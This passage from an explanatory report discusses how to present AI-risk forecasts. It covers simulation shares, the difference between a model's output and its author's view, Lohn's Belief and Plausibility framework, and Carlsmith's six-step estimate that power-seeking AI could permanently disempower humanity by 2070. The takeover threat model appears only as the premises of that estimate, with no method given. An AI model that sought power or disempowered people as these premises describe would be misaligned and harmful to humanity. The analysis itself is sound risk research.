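A report that gives a share of simulations needs to explain what that share means. Tadepalli warned readers that an intelligence explosion in 49% of simulations doesn't mean a 49% chance of one. Weighting the four estimates of efficiency growth equally would lower the share without adding any evidence about AI. The share is a probability only if somebody believes the distributions, including their correlations, and also trusts the equations.

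Tadepalli's other headline figure is more robust. Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of draws, which makes efficiency the more likely bottleneck. Both returns are ratios with the growth of research staff in the denominator, so that growth cancels out when you compare them, and the comparison doesn't depend on whether either ratio is above 1. Authors should look for conclusions like this and put them first.

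The author also has to state what the forecast assumes. Before August 2026, the AI Futures Project's documents implied that its dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, but some of its forecasters assumed that nobody would. Differences between the forecasters' dates could therefore partly reflect different assumptions about a slowdown. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, all the dates now assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible.

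### Keeping the model apart from its author's view

A model's output and its author's opinion are separate pieces of evidence. In December 2025, Lifland did well to publish both of his median dates for the Automated Coder, late 2030 from the model and mid-2032 for his overall forecast. A reader who trusts the model but not Lifland's instincts can use the first date. Both dates should be cited with the month he published them, because his forecast had moved earlier by the following April.

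Reporting both the model's figure and the forecaster's own, instead of a blend of the two, also lets people check later whether the adjustment was an improvement. For AI 2027, the model's median for the superhuman coder was December 2028 and Lifland's own was 2030. He now thinks his own date looks more accurate, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. In the same update, another forecaster lowers the model's probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%, because the model seems overconfident.

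Publishing the code lets other people find mistakes. Saltelli and colleagues remark that modellers who vary all their inputs at once almost always discover errors. Outsiders found problems in AI 2027's code, and correcting them moved the median of Lifland's model by more than two years. An interactive version also lets people rerun a model with new inputs, as a forecaster did with Davidson's in 2025.

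Visitors to an interactive model may mistake its default settings for the authors' joint opinion. The AI Futures Project's website originally opened with Lifland's inputs, and four newspapers reported the result as Kokotajlo's view, even though the site said whose inputs they were. The project has since made Kokotajlo's inputs the default, but showing a name and a date beside the headline result would be safer.

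### Reporting ignorance as well as probability

All these rules still produce a probability, which some risk analysts think is the wrong thing to report. Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that a single number does not distinguish randomness from ignorance.

Suppose a six-sided die has a star on one side, nothing on two others, and three hidden sides. At least one side has a star, so Lohn calls 1/6 the Belief that a star will come up. At most four sides can have one, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. Someone who wanted a probability might say 1/3, the share of stars among the visible sides.

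For a catastrophe, Lohn asks the expert to divide a total weight of 1 among certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). Then

Belief = C

Plausibility = 1 − N = C + I

probability = C / (C + N)

The concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration began with a median estimate of 25%. An expert who puts a weight of 0.25 on catastrophe, 0.75 on safety and 0 on "don't know" would give that probability, and so would one whose weights are 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. The first expert has weighed a lot of evidence and thinks it mostly points to safety. The second knows almost nothing, and has a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%. A policymaker who hears only "25%" can't tell them apart, although research might change the second expert's mind far more.

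Combining experts' estimates is harder. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe, another is 20% certain, and their evidence is independent. The combined estimate depends on what the remaining 85% and 80% represent.

If the experts' remaining weights of 0.85 and 0.8 represent ignorance, neither expert has evidence against catastrophe, and the combined Belief in catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 32%. If those weights represent certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the experts partly contradict each other. The weight on both expecting catastrophe is 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, the weight on both expecting safety is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, and the remaining 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and rescales the rest, so Belief is 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance.

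| What the remaining 85% and 80% mean | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | either | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

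The same two opening figures therefore give a Belief between 3% and 32%. Lohn admits that having several rules, which sometimes give strange results, is an important shortcoming. Both rules also assume independent evidence, but most AI experts have read the same arguments. For that case, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling instead, which gives a Belief of 5.2% for the two unreliable experts.

The formula for turning the weights into a probability is also a problem. If an expert has a little evidence for catastrophe and none against, it gives a 100% probability of catastrophe, however little the expert knows.

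It also fails for a chain of steps. Suppose half the weight on each of Carlsmith's premises goes to "unknown" and the other half is split in his proportions, so that a 40% premise becomes 0.2 for, 0.3 against and 0.5 unknown. If the evidence on each premise is separate, the Beliefs multiply to 0.08% and the Plausibilities to 29%. Converting these totals back gives a probability of about 0.1% instead of Carlsmith's 5%, even though converting each premise separately gives his original figure.

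Carlsmith calls his numbers unstable and asks readers to hold them lightly, but he still gives them because he thinks they communicate his best guesses better than a phrase like "significant risk" and make productive disagreement easier. The reviews support him. If the reviewers had written only that they found the risk small or serious, nobody could have worked out that they disagreed most about alignment difficulty and disempowerment.

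Carlsmith also points out that people who try to influence the future are often in effect betting on it, whether or not they write down a forecast. A government deciding whether a safety measure is worth its cost needs some idea of how likely the danger is, and a Belief of 0.1% with a Plausibility of 99.7% is too wide a range to provide one.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities. He would have them also ask how strong the evidence is that an event will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Those questions are worth asking even if nobody applies Dempster's rule to the answers. For example, they would distinguish a survey respondent who is sure that the chance of survival is about 50% from one who has no idea what the chance is.

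### One estimate, reported badly and well

Here is a poor report of Carlsmith's six-step estimate:

> Our model shows that the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI is 5.14%. A sensitivity analysis confirms this result because changing any of the six inputs by 10% keeps the risk between 4.6% and 5.7%.

This way of reporting the result omits the date and the fact that the inputs are one person's judgements, and it is more precise than anyone's knowledge justifies. The sensitivity analysis is worthless because the same test would have "confirmed" the product of any six numbers. Raising the last premise's probability, 95%, by a tenth would also give 104.5%, which is impossible.

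A better report takes more space:

In April 2021, Carlsmith estimated a chance of about 5% that by 2070 AI systems that seek power in unintended ways will cause an existential catastrophe by permanently disempowering humanity. He multiplied six subjective probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps: that such systems will be feasible (65%), that there will be strong incentives to build them (80%), that safe versions will be much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones (40%), that some will cause over $1 trillion of damage (65%), that this will grow into permanent disempowerment (40%) and that disempowerment will be a catastrophe (95%). His low-end values give about 1% and his high-end values about 40%, but this range is not a confidence interval. Alignment difficulty and disempowerment have the most room to raise the total, which would be 13% if either were certain and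 32% if both were. These two steps are probably correlated, so drawing their values independently would give too narrow a spread. Ten reviewers' own figures give totals from almost zero to 44%, with a median of 3% and an arithmetic mean of 10%. A version with three steps gives nearly the same total as Carlsmith's six, but it is a weak check because he chose those numbers too. The six steps leave out some routes to the same outcome, for which he would add one or two percentage points. They also leave out all catastrophes that don't involve AI seeking power. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new values for the six steps.
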